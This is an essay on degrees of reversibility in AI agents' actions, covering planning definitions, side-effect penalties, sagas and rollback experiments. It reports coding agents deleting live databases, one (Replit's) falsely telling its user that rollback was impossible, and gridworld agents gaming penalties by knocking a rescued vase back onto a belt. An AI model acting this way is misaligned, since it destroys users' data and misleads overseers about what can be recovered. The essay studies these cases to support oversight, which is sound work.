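# Degrees of reversibility in the actions of AI agents

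## What it means to undo an action

The reversibility of an AI agent's action is the extent to which someone can undo it. Agents now edit files, buy tickets, write to customers and change company records, and they sometimes make mistakes. Anyone who deploys one must decide which actions it may take alone and which a person should approve first, and a common test is whether a mistake would be easy to undo.

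An agent is an AI system that acts through tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and gives running code, calling outside services and sending messages as examples. A language model on its own only produces text. Surrounding software picks out the requests in that text (open this page, delete that file), carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then writes its next request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the tools and this connecting code "scaffolding", and lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the tools.

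A tool call is a single use of a tool. Researchers usually count an agent's actions in tool calls. Anthropic did so because it can see the individual calls that its customers' agents make but can't reliably group them into whole jobs. A weakness of this unit is that two identical calls, such as two that delete a file, can have completely different consequences if a copy exists in only one case.

Consider an assistant at a small travel firm, an agent with access to the firm's files, email and booking system. In one week it makes five mistakes:

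1. It edits a shared document, a list of hotel prices, and gets a price wrong.
2. It cancels a booking that the customer wanted to keep.
3. It deletes the database that holds the firm's bookings.
4. It sends the customer list to a wrong address.
5. It wrongly tells a traveller that a flight is cancelled.

Each of these actions takes a single tool call and perhaps one second. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker declare whether the tool changes anything and whether the change is destructive or only adds something. The program that runs the agent can use those labels to decide whether to ask a person first. None of the labels describes reversibility, and destructiveness is a poor substitute. Overwriting a price in the shared document is destructive even though the old version may be easy to restore, while emailing the customer list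 destroys nothing and may be impossible to undo. A separate label marks tools that reach outside parties, which would cover the email but also an ordinary web search.

What counts as undoing an action also bears on one argument for letting agents act freely. The argument assumes that no small number of their mistakes matters much, a condition that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls low-stakes. The usual reason for believing this is that the mistakes are reversible. For example, *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) proposes that an agent may treat an action as less consequential if the cost of reversing it is guaranteed to stay below a small limit, and should otherwise turn to a person.

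### The agent's context and the world outside it

An agent's context is the text its model works from, including the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes the context from the state of the world, meaning whatever the agent's actions have changed outside the context. The context can always be restored, because software can delete everything after a chosen point and the model continues from there with no trace of the rest. The time and computing power already used are lost, but they do not affect which point to roll back to. The world can be restored only in part, and how much depends on the action. A better model does not remove this limit, since no planner can unsend an email that has already arrived.

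Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a menu that lets a user restore the conversation and the files to an earlier point, separately or together. It can restore files because it saves copies of them before its editing tools make changes. This generally doesn't cover changes the agent makes by running operating-system commands, or most edits by subagents, the helper agents it starts. By default, the program deletes the copies about 30 days after the session last saved one. So even for a user's own files on one laptop, whether a change can be undone this way depends on which tool made it and how long ago.

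Rolling back only one of the two creates new problems. If the files return to an earlier state and the conversation stays, the context may now contain false statements about the files. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) treats these stale claims as a separate problem. Rolling back only the conversation is worse. Suppose the travel assistant has paid a hotel deposit, and the firm then restores its context to the moment before the payment. The deposit is still paid, but the assistant has no record of it and may well pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, counts this kind of repetition after a restart among the most consequential recovery failures.

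*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's context and environment together and keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts, so the agent can start again from the same place knowing what went wrong. This works for a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment whose files and running programs other software can save and reload. The airline, the customers and the stranger at the wrong address are outside the sandbox, so restoring it does not reverse what the agent did to them. Payments and sent messages often have "no literal undo", as *Always-On Agents* puts it, because the agent does not own what it has changed. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey offer any rollback mechanism.

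### Restoring a state and compensating for a change

Undoing an action brings about a later state that matches the earlier one or makes up for the difference. It does not change what has already happened. If a database is missing for a morning before someone restores it from a backup, people may have acted on its absence.

Database engineers faced this problem decades before AI agents existed. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) distinguished actions that a system must be able to undo, such as an ordinary change to a record, from "real" actions that nobody can undo once they have happened, such as a cash machine paying out. Once a transaction (a group of changes that take effect together or not at all) has become final, only a further transaction can alter its effects. For example, a firm that has underpaid someone pays the missing sum. Gray called this a compensating transaction and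 pointed to bookkeepers, who had long followed the rule of never altering the books. They leave the wrong entry in place with a note and add a new entry to correct it.

Gray explained in an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, that the undo button in a word processor works because the program keeps a journal of the old values and can restore them. A hole drilled in a piece of metal cannot be undone this way.

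Restoration means returning the affected part of the world to its state before the action. Compensation is a further action that makes up for the first without restoring that state. For example, a recovered file has the same contents as before, whereas a traveller with a refunded ticket has the money but no seat. The refund is enough for someone who no longer wants to make the trip, but it doesn't help someone on the way to a wedding.

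The same distinction arises in international law. When the UN's International Law Commission (2001) set out what a state owes after a wrongful act, it found two definitions of restitution in use: restoring the situation that existed before the act, or creating the situation that would exist now if the act had never happened. The Commission chose the first, partly because it requires only a finding of fact and no guess about what would otherwise have happened. Someone who gets seized goods back has still gone without them in the meantime, and under the Commission's scheme that loss is a matter for compensation. Similarly, the travel firm's backup restores the records but does not make up for the morning's lost work.

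Exact restoration is also harder than the presence of an undo command suggests. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The price list can meet all three if no customer has read the changed version. The customer list fails the third as soon as an outsider receives it, even if the firm has kept copies.

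Even a restoration that meets these conditions can do damage. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi followed an agent's edit to a file with a simulated colleague's edit to a different paragraph. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file returned the starting contents exactly but erased the colleague's edit in all four test files. A merge, which compared the saved copy with the later versions and removed only the agent's change, kept the colleague's edit every time. When the two edits touched the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was. The files were small and artificial, but the result is a good reason to define restoration by the part of the world the action affected, because returning everything to an earlier moment also undoes legitimate changes other people have made since.

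Published classifications disagree about where email belongs. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary on-screen programs, likewise lists a cancellation message after an erroneous notification as compensation. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their irreversible class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The classifications disagree because the first two classify an action by whether a later state would be acceptable, and the others by whether the earlier state can return. A single label for email is too coarse, because a correction may do nearly all that anyone needs after the false flight notice, but there is nothing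 to correct in the customer list.

### Three senses of "reversible"

People who call an action reversible may mean any of the following.

- **Reversible in principle:** some sequence of available actions would restore the earlier state, whatever it costs and however long it takes.
- **Reversible at acceptable cost:** someone can reach the earlier state, or an accepted equivalent, at a cost low enough that acting now beats waiting to learn more.
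- **Reversed before harm:** someone does in fact undo the action before it has hurt anyone's interests.

The law of restitution already covers all three concerns. Under the rules of the International Law Commission, a state need not restore what is materially impossible to restore, nor take on a burden out of all proportion to the benefit, and it may still owe something for the period before the restoration. Canonaco and colleagues use a shopping agent to show how the burden of undoing an action can vary. The agent can remove an item from the cart in one easy step. Once an order has shipped, undoing it requires a return, which their model weights ten times as heavily as any other step. Both actions can be undone, but they suggest that only the order may need a person's approval.

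The verdicts for the travel firm depend on the details, so suppose the following. The shared document keeps its old versions, and someone spots the wrong price within minutes. The customer whose booking was cancelled can still get a seat on the same flight, but at a much higher fare. The database has a backup from the night before, and the staff can re-enter the day's bookings from confirmation emails. A stranger opens the customer list. The traveller who received the false notice is due to fly the next morning.

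| The assistant's action | Reversible in principle? | Reversible at acceptable cost? | Reversed before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Edits the shared document | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody has yet quoted the wrong price |
| 2. Cancels the booking | Yes, while seats remain | No: the new fare is far dearer than a question to the customer would have been | Yes for the traveller, if the firm rebooks before departure |
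| 3. Deletes the database | Yes, from the backup and the emails | No: about a day's work, to save a minute's check | No: the firm cannot serve customers meanwhile |
| 4. Sends out the customer list | No | No | No |
| 5. Sends the false flight notice | Not strictly: the traveller remembers both messages | Yes: a correction takes a minute | Only if the correction comes before the traveller acts on the notice |

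No two rows agree. The most instructive pair is the booking and the flight notice, which have opposite results in the first two columns. The booking can be fully reversed, but at a cost the firm would much rather not pay. The notice cannot be reversed if the earlier state includes a traveller who had no reason to doubt the firm's messages, but a correction costs almost nothing and may still get that traveller to the gate on time. The second sense adds a limit on cost, but it also accepts an equivalent where the first requires the original state, so it is not simply a stricter version of the first.

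The answers in the table would change if the facts were different. If the airline reinstated cancelled bookings free of charge within a day, and the firm noticed in time, every answer in the second row would be yes. If the assistant had deleted the backup and the emails along with the database, every answer in the third row would be no. A firm could find out both of these things in advance. It could not find out in advance when the traveller would read the false notice, or how soon afterwards they would give up the seat or buy another ticket, and the answers in the last column depend on that timing. The program has to decide whether to ask a person first, and it must do so before any of this happens.

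## Reversible in principle

An AI agent deciding whether to ask a person before acting cannot predict when someone will notice a mistake, but it can sometimes determine whether the action can be undone at all. Researchers in AI planning have formulated this question most precisely. They write programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal.

In a planner's model of the world, a state is a complete list of facts, such as "the truck is in town A" and "the parcel is in the truck". An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it changes. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) defines an action *a* as reversible in a state *s* if some sequence of actions π, carried out after *a*, leads back to exactly *s*, so that π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*. The sequence can be any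 length and need not resemble the action it undoes.

Their example is a truck that drives from A to B on one-way roads and cannot turn round. If other roads lead from B to C and from C to A, two more drives bring it back. If no route leads back to A, the first drive was irreversible. Neither the driver's skill nor the price of fuel affects whether the drive is reversible.

### One plan for every state, or a different plan for each

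The truck can be driven back the same way wherever its parcels are and whatever else is happening. Planning researchers call an action like this uniformly reversible, meaning that a single plan undoes it from every state under consideration. Thomas Eiter, Esra Erdem and Wolfgang Faber introduced such fixed "reverse plans" in 2008. In *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (2020), Morak, Chrpa and colleagues proposed a broader definition that also covers actions whose reversal depends on the state.

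Now suppose that each town has room for only one truck. When another truck is parked in C, the driver needs a different route, perhaps through D. The drive from A to B may still be reversible from every state, but no single plan works in all of them. Chrpa and colleagues handle this non-uniform case by dividing the states into groups and finding one plan for each group.

The difference matters a good deal for software agents because they often overwrite data. Say the travel assistant from the earlier example sets a hotel price to 90 without checking the old price. The document now contains 90 whether the old price was 100 or 120. A fixed plan applied to the same document always gives the same result, so it can restore at most one of the two old prices. Canonaco and colleagues use this argument as a quick test. If an action changes a fact that its preconditions leave open, no single plan can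 reverse it from every state.

The overwritten price is nevertheless reversible in the non-uniform sense. If it was 120, the plan "write 120" restores it, and if it was 100, "write 100" does. The definition only requires that the right plan exists for each earlier state, even if nobody knows which plan that is, as may happen when there is no record of the old price. So an action can pass the planners' test and still be impossible to undo in practice, even for someone with unlimited money and time.

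Finding out whether a plan exists is also hard. Morak and colleagues showed in 2020 that checking reversibility is at least as hard as planning in general, for which every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the number of facts. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, published by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues in July 2026, extended the definitions to general rules, such as "unloading a parcel undoes loading it", which hold for any truck and any parcel. No program can decide every case if the rule may carry any logical condition on the states it applies to. A program can do so when the set of objects is known and finite, though the computation may be enormous.

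Canonaco and colleagues tested their planning methods on 1,871 actions from standard planning puzzles, in which the complete rules are known. They found at least a possible way back for 900 actions, proved that 158 were irreversible and could not settle the remaining 813. An agent in a real company does not have a complete list of rules, so a search for a way back will presumably leave a larger share undecided.

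Those puzzles include actions with uncertain outcomes, which make "some plan leads back" ambiguous. Canonaco and colleagues call it weak reversal if the plan leads back only when things go well, and strong reversal if it leads back whatever happens. Their shopping agent shows a case between the two. After placing an order, the agent wants to return to the state in which the item was in its cart and nothing was on order. It cancels the order or returns the goods, searches for the item again and adds it to the cart. The last step can fail because the item has just sold out, and then the agent has to search again. If every possible outcome eventually occurs, the agent will succeed at some point, but no number of attempts is guaranteed to be enough. Of the 900 actions, 506 had a way back of this kind. They count as reversible in principle, since that sense sets no time limit, but only on the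 assumption that the shop will restock the item, which fails if the product is discontinued.

### Measuring how reversible an action is

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, wanted to measure how reversible an action is, not only whether it can be reversed. Their aim was to stop agents from causing damage that the reward did not penalize. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) examines the obvious remedy of subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent makes an earlier state unreachable. This penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

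Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach and uses the average as the penalty. A room with three vases, each either whole or broken, has eight possible states. While all the vases are whole, the agent can reach any of them. After it breaks one, it can reach only four, so the penalty is 4/8. If it breaks all three, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 7/8. The full version also discounts states that take many steps to reach, so a change that is slow to undo receives a partial penalty.

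The same paper also uses a small grid in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. But after pushing it back, the agent is on the other side of the box from where it began. The agent's position is part of the state, so both pushes are irreversible by the strict definition. The simple penalty was equally high for both and failed to stop the agent from pushing the box into the corner. Relative reachability penalises the push into the corner more heavily, because that push makes every state with the box anywhere else unreachable.

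*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all the ways an agent could behave afterwards, of getting back to the earlier state. A degree of 1 means the action is reversible, and 0 means it is irreversible. The paper also defines a version with a limit on the number of steps. One of its examples comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper can push boxes but not pull them. A single push against a wall takes at least 17 moves to undo, because the keeper has to push the box elsewhere, walk round it and push it again from another side. This push has a degree of 0 with a limit of 10 steps and a degree of 1 with a limit of 20.

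The degree of reversibility is usually too hard to compute exactly, so Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model to estimate it by predicting which of two moments from an agent's experience came first. If two situations always occur in the same order, the step between them is probably hard to reverse. They tested this in a grid where walking damages the grass but not the stone path. An agent that rejected any move with a low estimated reversibility learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass during training, though its reward did not depend on the grass.

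The paper acknowledges that if an agent always visits one place before another out of habit, the model may mistake the habit for an irreversible change. Its experiments reduce this risk by using agents that keep learning and act partly at random. Records of office work have no such randomness. Staff may rarely restore deleted files because they seldom need to, and a model trained on those records could easily classify deletion as irreversible.

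### The same state, under which description?

Most people would call the push to the right reversible because they don't care where the robot ends up, so their judgement leaves the robot's final position out of the description of the state. Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) uses the example of a bucket of water to argue that every judgement of reversibility leaves out part of the state, and that only human preferences can settle what to leave out.

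In the thought experiment, a robot has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket at the edge holds water with a slightly different mix of salts from the pool's, and the robot's fastest route involves kicking the bucket into the pool. If people care only about having roughly the same amount of water in the bucket, the robot can undo the kick by refilling it. If they care about the exact balance of salts, undoing the kick takes a lot of difficult work. If they care about the particular molecules, the kick is irreversible, even though it is physically identical in all three cases.

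Armstrong then gives reasons why someone might care which water is in the bucket. It might be ordinary water, water with a salt balance prepared for an industrial process, or water from the last bath that someone's husband took before he died. A robot that knows only physics and chemistry can't tell which of these it is about to kick. It also can't play safe by avoiding every permanent change, because almost any action permanently changes something that somebody could conceivably value, so the robot would never move.

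So whether an action is reversible can depend entirely on how detailed the description of the state is. Almost nothing an agent does is reversible if the description includes every molecule, but almost everything is if the description is coarse enough. For example, if the state includes only whether the travel firm has a customer list, emailing the list to a stranger doesn't change the state.

Several readers replied that a robot could manage without knowing what people value. One, Michael Cohen, suggested measuring how much the kick reduces the robot's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Few goals depend on particular molecules, and losing a salt mixture that is expensive to recreate would reduce that ability more than losing a cheap one. Another, Donald Hobson, proposed looking at the later effects of the change. If the water will go into a nuclear reactor that explodes when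 the salt is wrong, a tiny change in the bucket has an enormous effect elsewhere, and the robot should leave the bucket alone.

These proposals handle the industrial bucket well but the bath water badly. Hardly any goals depend on whose bath it was, and if nobody sees the robot refill the bucket, the swap may have no large effects. Armstrong made a similar point in reply to Hobson, saying that when people just need some liquid, even tinted alcohol would be an acceptable replacement, but for the bereaved spouse any change is irreversible. Krakovna accepted the central point and thought that a measure of side effects may use some information about human preferences, as long as it doesn't need a full account of them. She suggested that part of this information could come from how people have already arranged the world. For example, a bucket that someone has sealed and labelled is probably there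 on purpose.

When an agent works with files and databases, someone also has to decide what counts as the original state. In their recovery experiments, Waghmare and Sufi created and then deleted a table in SQLite, a widely used database program. The database returned to its earlier state when the table was an ordinary one, but when the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite left behind an empty internal table that had not been there before. Few users would notice this table, but the researchers counted it as a failure of exact restoration because they had defined the state to include every table. They had excluded the layout of the data in the file on disk, and the ordinary table might also have failed under a stricter definition.

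### Reversible by whom?

The planners' definition refers to "some sequence of actions" but does not specify who can take them. This causes no confusion in a puzzle with one truck. At the travel firm, however, the assistant may have permission to delete the bookings database while only an administrator can restore the backup. The deletion is then reversible for the firm but irreversible for the assistant. Similarly, the airline may be able to give back a cancelled seat when the firm cannot.

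Waghmare and Sufi therefore judge every action relative to a particular actor and the permissions it already has. Their three requirements for exact restoration each add something the planning definition omits. The earlier state must be on record, so that the actor can tell which of the many possible plans is the right one. The actor must be able to write that state back without help, which excludes plans that rely on other people's actions. And no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it, because a person's memory of it is also part of the world and no command can reset it.

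Meeting one requirement does not help with the others. An audit log, which lists every change to a system, may contain the hotel's old price, but the assistant may still have no way to write it back. Timing matters too, because an overwrite may leave nothing to record. In the design that Waghmare and Sufi propose, software saves the earlier state and confirms the copy before the agent acts. If the copy fails, the action keeps the rating it would have had without a copy. In their file tests that rating was "irreversible", so when they made saving impossible, the system held back the agent's edit every time.

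Other software works out for itself how to undo an action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls and consults a hand-written list of which tools undo which. If the program can assemble a sequence that reverses the call, it scores the sequence by its weakest step and refuses the call if the score is too low. *POLAR* describes the sequence as a hypothesis, not as proof that recovery would work. The program checks the sequence against the current records but does not simulate the state that the action would leave behind.

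The program was tested on simulated customer service, with six models in each of three industries. In the airline tasks, four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher with the program than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two strongest models scored lower. In retail, five of the six scored lower, two of them by more than 0.2. These scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the program prevented. They suggest that a check on reversibility is a poor guide to whether an agent should act, since customers often want things done that are hard to undo.

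### When going back destroys something

Classical planning assumes that only the agent's own actions change the world. Under that assumption, returning to an earlier state is harmless because it removes only the agent's mistake. But other users and programs can also change shared files and databases, so restoring an earlier state may remove their changes too.

Waghmare and Sufi tested how undoing an agent's action affects other people's work. Their file experiment compared restoring the whole file, merging, and a more cautious method that restored the saved copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent did. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's edit in all eight trials that had one. The cautious method never destroyed anything, but it left the agent's mistake in place whenever a colleague had since edited the file. Only merging could remove the mistake and keep the later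 edit.

They ran similar tests on SQLite and Git, the program most software developers use to record successive versions of their files. A commit is one recorded version. The tests covered 16 situations with two sample texts each, and repeating them all gave the same results. The table shows a selection.

| The agent's action | What else was going on | Method of undoing it | Was the agent's change gone? | Did other people's work survive? |
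|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a file | A colleague then edits another paragraph | Restore the whole saved copy | Yes | No |
| Edits a file | A colleague then edits another paragraph | Merge | Yes | Yes |
| Edits a file | A colleague then edits the same line | Merge | No, the merge stopped | Yes |
| Makes a Git commit | A merge was in progress | Git's soft reset | Yes, but Git lost its record of the merge | No later work to lose |
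| Makes a Git commit | A colleague then makes another commit | Step back by one commit | No | No, the colleague's commit left the branch |
| Creates a database table | Someone then adds a row to it | Delete the table | Yes | No |
| Changes a database row | Someone then changes a different row | Write the old value back if the row is otherwise unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Changes a database row | Someone then changes the same row | Write the old value back if the row is otherwise unchanged | No, the command did nothing | Yes |

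The soft reset is the documented way to undo a commit. It moves the project back by one version and leaves the files as they are. It worked perfectly in ordinary cases, but not during merges. While a developer is merging two lines of work, Git keeps marker files to show that the merge is in progress. When the agent committed during a merge and someone then undid the commit, this restored the files but not the markers. A developer who carried on without noticing would create an ordinary commit, and the project's history would no longer show that the second line of work had been merged.

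Stepping back by one commit after a colleague had added another was worse, because it removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's. The colleague's file was still on disk, however. The deleted table is perhaps the most troubling case, because the result looks like a success. The database matches its original state exactly, so someone who compared it with a backup would find nothing wrong, even though the new row would be gone.

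These were small artificial cases, chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble, so they can't be used to estimate how often undoing goes wrong in ordinary use. But they show that restoring the starting state can itself destroy things. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of recovery has to measure separately whether the mistaken change is gone and whether legitimate later work is still there.

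The same danger had appeared in the grid environments of Krakovna and colleagues, where the agents themselves did the damage. In one, a plate of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state took the plate off the belt before it reached the customer. In another, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt, but was penalised for any difference from the world as it would have been without the agent. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. These two baselines, the starting state and the world without the agent, are the two definitions of restitution that the International Law Commission had to choose between, and a machine that follows either one literally can cause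 harm.

### Wrong judgements in both directions

People and programs misjudge whether an action can be undone, sometimes by being too optimistic. Waghmare and Sufi provisionally listed a Git commit as restorable because its undo was documented, but then found in their own experiment that merge markers were lost. An undo command is designed for particular situations, which may not include the agent's.

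Whether text typed into a web form can be recovered after the tab is closed depends on the browser, the kind of text box and whether the page saves the text itself. The same researchers typed text into a form, closed the tab without saving and then used the browser's command for reopening it. In Chromium and Firefox, text in a plain box came back exactly, but in Safari the box was empty. Text in an editor that allows bold type and links was lost in all three browsers. When the page itself had been saving every keystroke, the text came back in all three. An agent makes the same tool call to close the tab in each case, so neither "reversible" nor "irreversible" describes that call accurately in general.

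Judgements of reversibility can also be too pessimistic, typically because people have overlooked an existing copy. In November 2026 the law professor William Baude recovered deleted notes through Dropbox, which stores copies of users' files online.

In a better-known case from July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. By his account, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. A language model can make confident statements about backups without checking them, so the agent's claim was weak evidence, and the only real test was to attempt a restoration. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might never have recovered the data, even though recovery was possible.

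## Reversible at acceptable cost

Undoing an action may take so much money or effort that the agent should have asked first, as with the cancelled booking that the travel firm could restore only at a much higher fare. To decide whether an action is reversible at acceptable cost, someone has to add up everything that undoing it would take and compare that with what would be lost by waiting to learn more.

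### What going back costs, and who pays

The cost of reversing an action has four parts. Recovery work is the time people spend finding out what happened, putting it right and checking the result. Fees are payments to outsiders, such as cancellation charges. Lost later work is legitimate work that people did after the restore point and now have to repeat. Residual loss is what remains lost after the best available restoration and compensation.

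Two of the travel assistant's mistakes show how differently these parts can fall.

| Part of the cost | The assistant cancels a booking | The assistant deletes the bookings database | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work of recovery | Staff phone the airline and rebook | Staff find the cause, load last night's backup and check it | The firm's staff |
| Fees | The higher fare | Perhaps a charge for emergency technical help | The customer or the firm, depending on their contract |
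| Lost later work | None, if the customer gets the same flight | The bookings made since the backup, which staff retype from emails | The firm's staff |
| Residual loss | The seat that the customer had chosen | Sales to people who went elsewhere during the outage | The customer in the first case, the firm in the second |

The firm's owner decides whether the assistant may cancel and delete without asking. Allowing this saves the owner a few interruptions a day, but when something goes wrong, the staff stay late and the customer may have to pay the new fare. The firm can refund the fare difference, but that only moves the cost from the customer to the firm.

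An agent's action may also harm people who had no say in using the agent. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that rental companies use to run their businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the resulting 30-hour outage also disrupted those companies, which had not chosen to give an agent access to anything.

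How much later work is lost depends partly on how far back someone goes. Zhai and colleagues study users who change their instructions while an agent is working. They define the cost of adapting as the cost of compensation plus the work the agent abandons. Restarting abandons all of the work. Their alternative finds the agent's first step that conflicts with the new instructions and has no exact inverse. The agent returns to the point just before that step, compensates for what it did after that point, and continues.

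They tested this on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. The results were about as good as those of a full restart, but the agent wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The proof that this is the best place to return to assumes that going further back never makes compensation cheaper. That may not hold for travel bookings. If a customer can cancel a whole package free of charge but must pay to change the hotel, cancelling everything and booking again is cheaper.

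Often, though, the fees apply whichever earlier point the agent returns to. Zhai and colleagues conclude that only different tools or a different order of work can reduce such costs, for example a booking tool with a free cancellation period or a plan that leaves the purchase until last.

### Undoing a chain of bookings

Agents often take several steps that are useful only together, so when a later step fails, the agent may have to undo earlier steps that succeeded. For example, if an agent books a flight to Lisbon but cannot find the traveler a place to stay, it may have to cancel the flight.

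A long database transaction may keep records locked while it runs, so that many short ones have to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed breaking such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. Each small transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes, and unrelated transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

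A saga consists of steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, with a compensating step Cᵢ for each Tᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁. Tⱼ itself needs no compensation, because each step either takes effect completely or not at all. The compensating steps run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

Suppose the travel assistant is booking a trip in three steps:

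1. It buys a flight for €400. The compensating step is to cancel the ticket, for which the airline keeps €60.
2. It reserves a hotel room for €300. The compensating step is to cancel the room, which is free until six that evening.
3. It tries to reserve a car, but the hire company has none left.

The third step has failed, so the assistant cancels the hotel and then the flight. The customer now has no trip and has lost €60. The saga has worked as designed, but it has compensated for the bookings without restoring the earlier state.

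The €60 may not be the whole cost. Each booking took effect immediately, so it could affect other people before the assistant cancelled it. If the flight was nearly full, another traveller may have found no seats and bought a more expensive ticket with a different airline. Cancelling puts the seat back on sale too late to help that traveller.

Undoing earlier steps may also be the wrong response to a failure. In an example from Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for people who build online services, a customer has booked three flights and then cannot get a room at the chosen hotel. Offering a different hotel is better than cancelling the flights, and the customer should decide, not the software. The same applies to the missing car, since many people would rather take a taxi than give up the holiday.

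The order of the steps also affects the cost. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return in a saga the pivot. Every step before the pivot should have a compensating step, and every step after it should be safe to repeat until it succeeds. For the trip to Lisbon, the assistant should reserve the hotel and the car first, if both allow free cancellation, and buy the ticket last. Then the lack of a car would have cost the customer nothing. The drawback is that the fare may rise, or the last seat may sell, while the assistant is looking for a car.

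### When a compensating step fails

A cancellation can fail, like any other action. If the hotel's booking system stops responding just as the assistant tries to cancel the room, the assistant can't tell whether the request never arrived or the hotel received it and the reply got lost.

When a compensating step fails, the usual remedy is to try again, so the step must be safe to repeat. Engineers call such a step idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Cancel reservation 4471" is idempotent, but "Refund €300" is not, because a second attempt may pay the customer twice. Microsoft also advises recording progress, so that the system can resume an interrupted compensation where it stopped, and alerting a person with the details if repeated attempts fail.

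Retrying takes time, however, and the free cancellation period ends at six. If the hotel's system comes back at seven, the customer owes for the first night. Reversing the booking was free when the assistant made it, but would then cost money because of a fault that had nothing to do with the assistant.

The assistant can run some compensating steps at the same time to finish faster, so it might cancel the flight while it is still trying to reach the hotel. If the hotel then refuses to cancel, the customer is left with a room in Lisbon and no flight there. If the assistant had tried the hotel first and stopped when it refused, the customer could have kept both. Compensation can itself be hard to reverse, so an agent that starts cancelling things automatically may turn a small failure into a larger one.

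*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of agents built on language models. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a $5,000 budget and five bookings, each with its own cancellation step. The system records, outside the models' context, what each agent did, which bookings depend on which others, and the details needed to cancel them, such as confirmation numbers and deadlines. If a booking fails, the system uses the recorded dependencies to find which others to cancel.

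They keep this record separately because models lose track of earlier details in long conversations. In one of their tests, Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, had to reschedule a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. It sent the host out of the house while the turkey was in the oven, although its instructions required somebody to stay at home. Current models are much stronger, but a confirmation number still belongs in a database, because a compensating step that uses the wrong number could cancel somebody else's room.

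*SagaLLM* promises either a completed plan or a return to the original state. But one of its compensating steps is cancelling a flight "with applicable fees", which does not fully restore the original state. The tests used scheduling puzzles, so they are evidence that external records help agents keep to their constraints, but they don't show how often a real airline or hotel would accept a cancellation.

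Agents that repair failing cloud services can use the same approach. If a repair doesn't work, the system undoes it before trying another, so failed attempts don't accumulate. The approach suits this work well because the company that runs the agent usually owns the servers too and can restore them without an outsider's consent.

### How much data, and how long

Database administrators judge recovery by two numbers. The recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent data, measured in time, that an organisation is prepared to lose. The recovery time objective is the longest it is prepared to wait for the system to work again. If these are one hour and four hours respectively, the organisation accepts that a failure at noon may destroy everything entered since 11 a.m., and expects the system to be running again by 4 p.m.

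The travel firm backs up its database every midnight. If the assistant deletes the database at four in the afternoon, the latest backup is sixteen hours old, and in the worst case it would be almost twenty-four. Hourly backups would cut the worst case to about an hour, but the firm would have to pay for them even in years when nothing goes wrong. The firm therefore pays part of the cost of reversing an action before anyone takes the action.

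A second copy of the database that immediately repeats every change protects well against a broken disk. It does little against an agent's mistaken deletion, because it repeats the deletion too. The firm needs at least one copy that lags behind, and one that the agent has no permission to delete.

Lowering one of the two numbers can raise the other during a recovery. PocketOS had to wait several days for Railway, which hosted its data, to recover a more recent backup, according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups*. A firm in that position can resume work immediately from an old copy and lose more data, or wait for a newer copy and lose more business.

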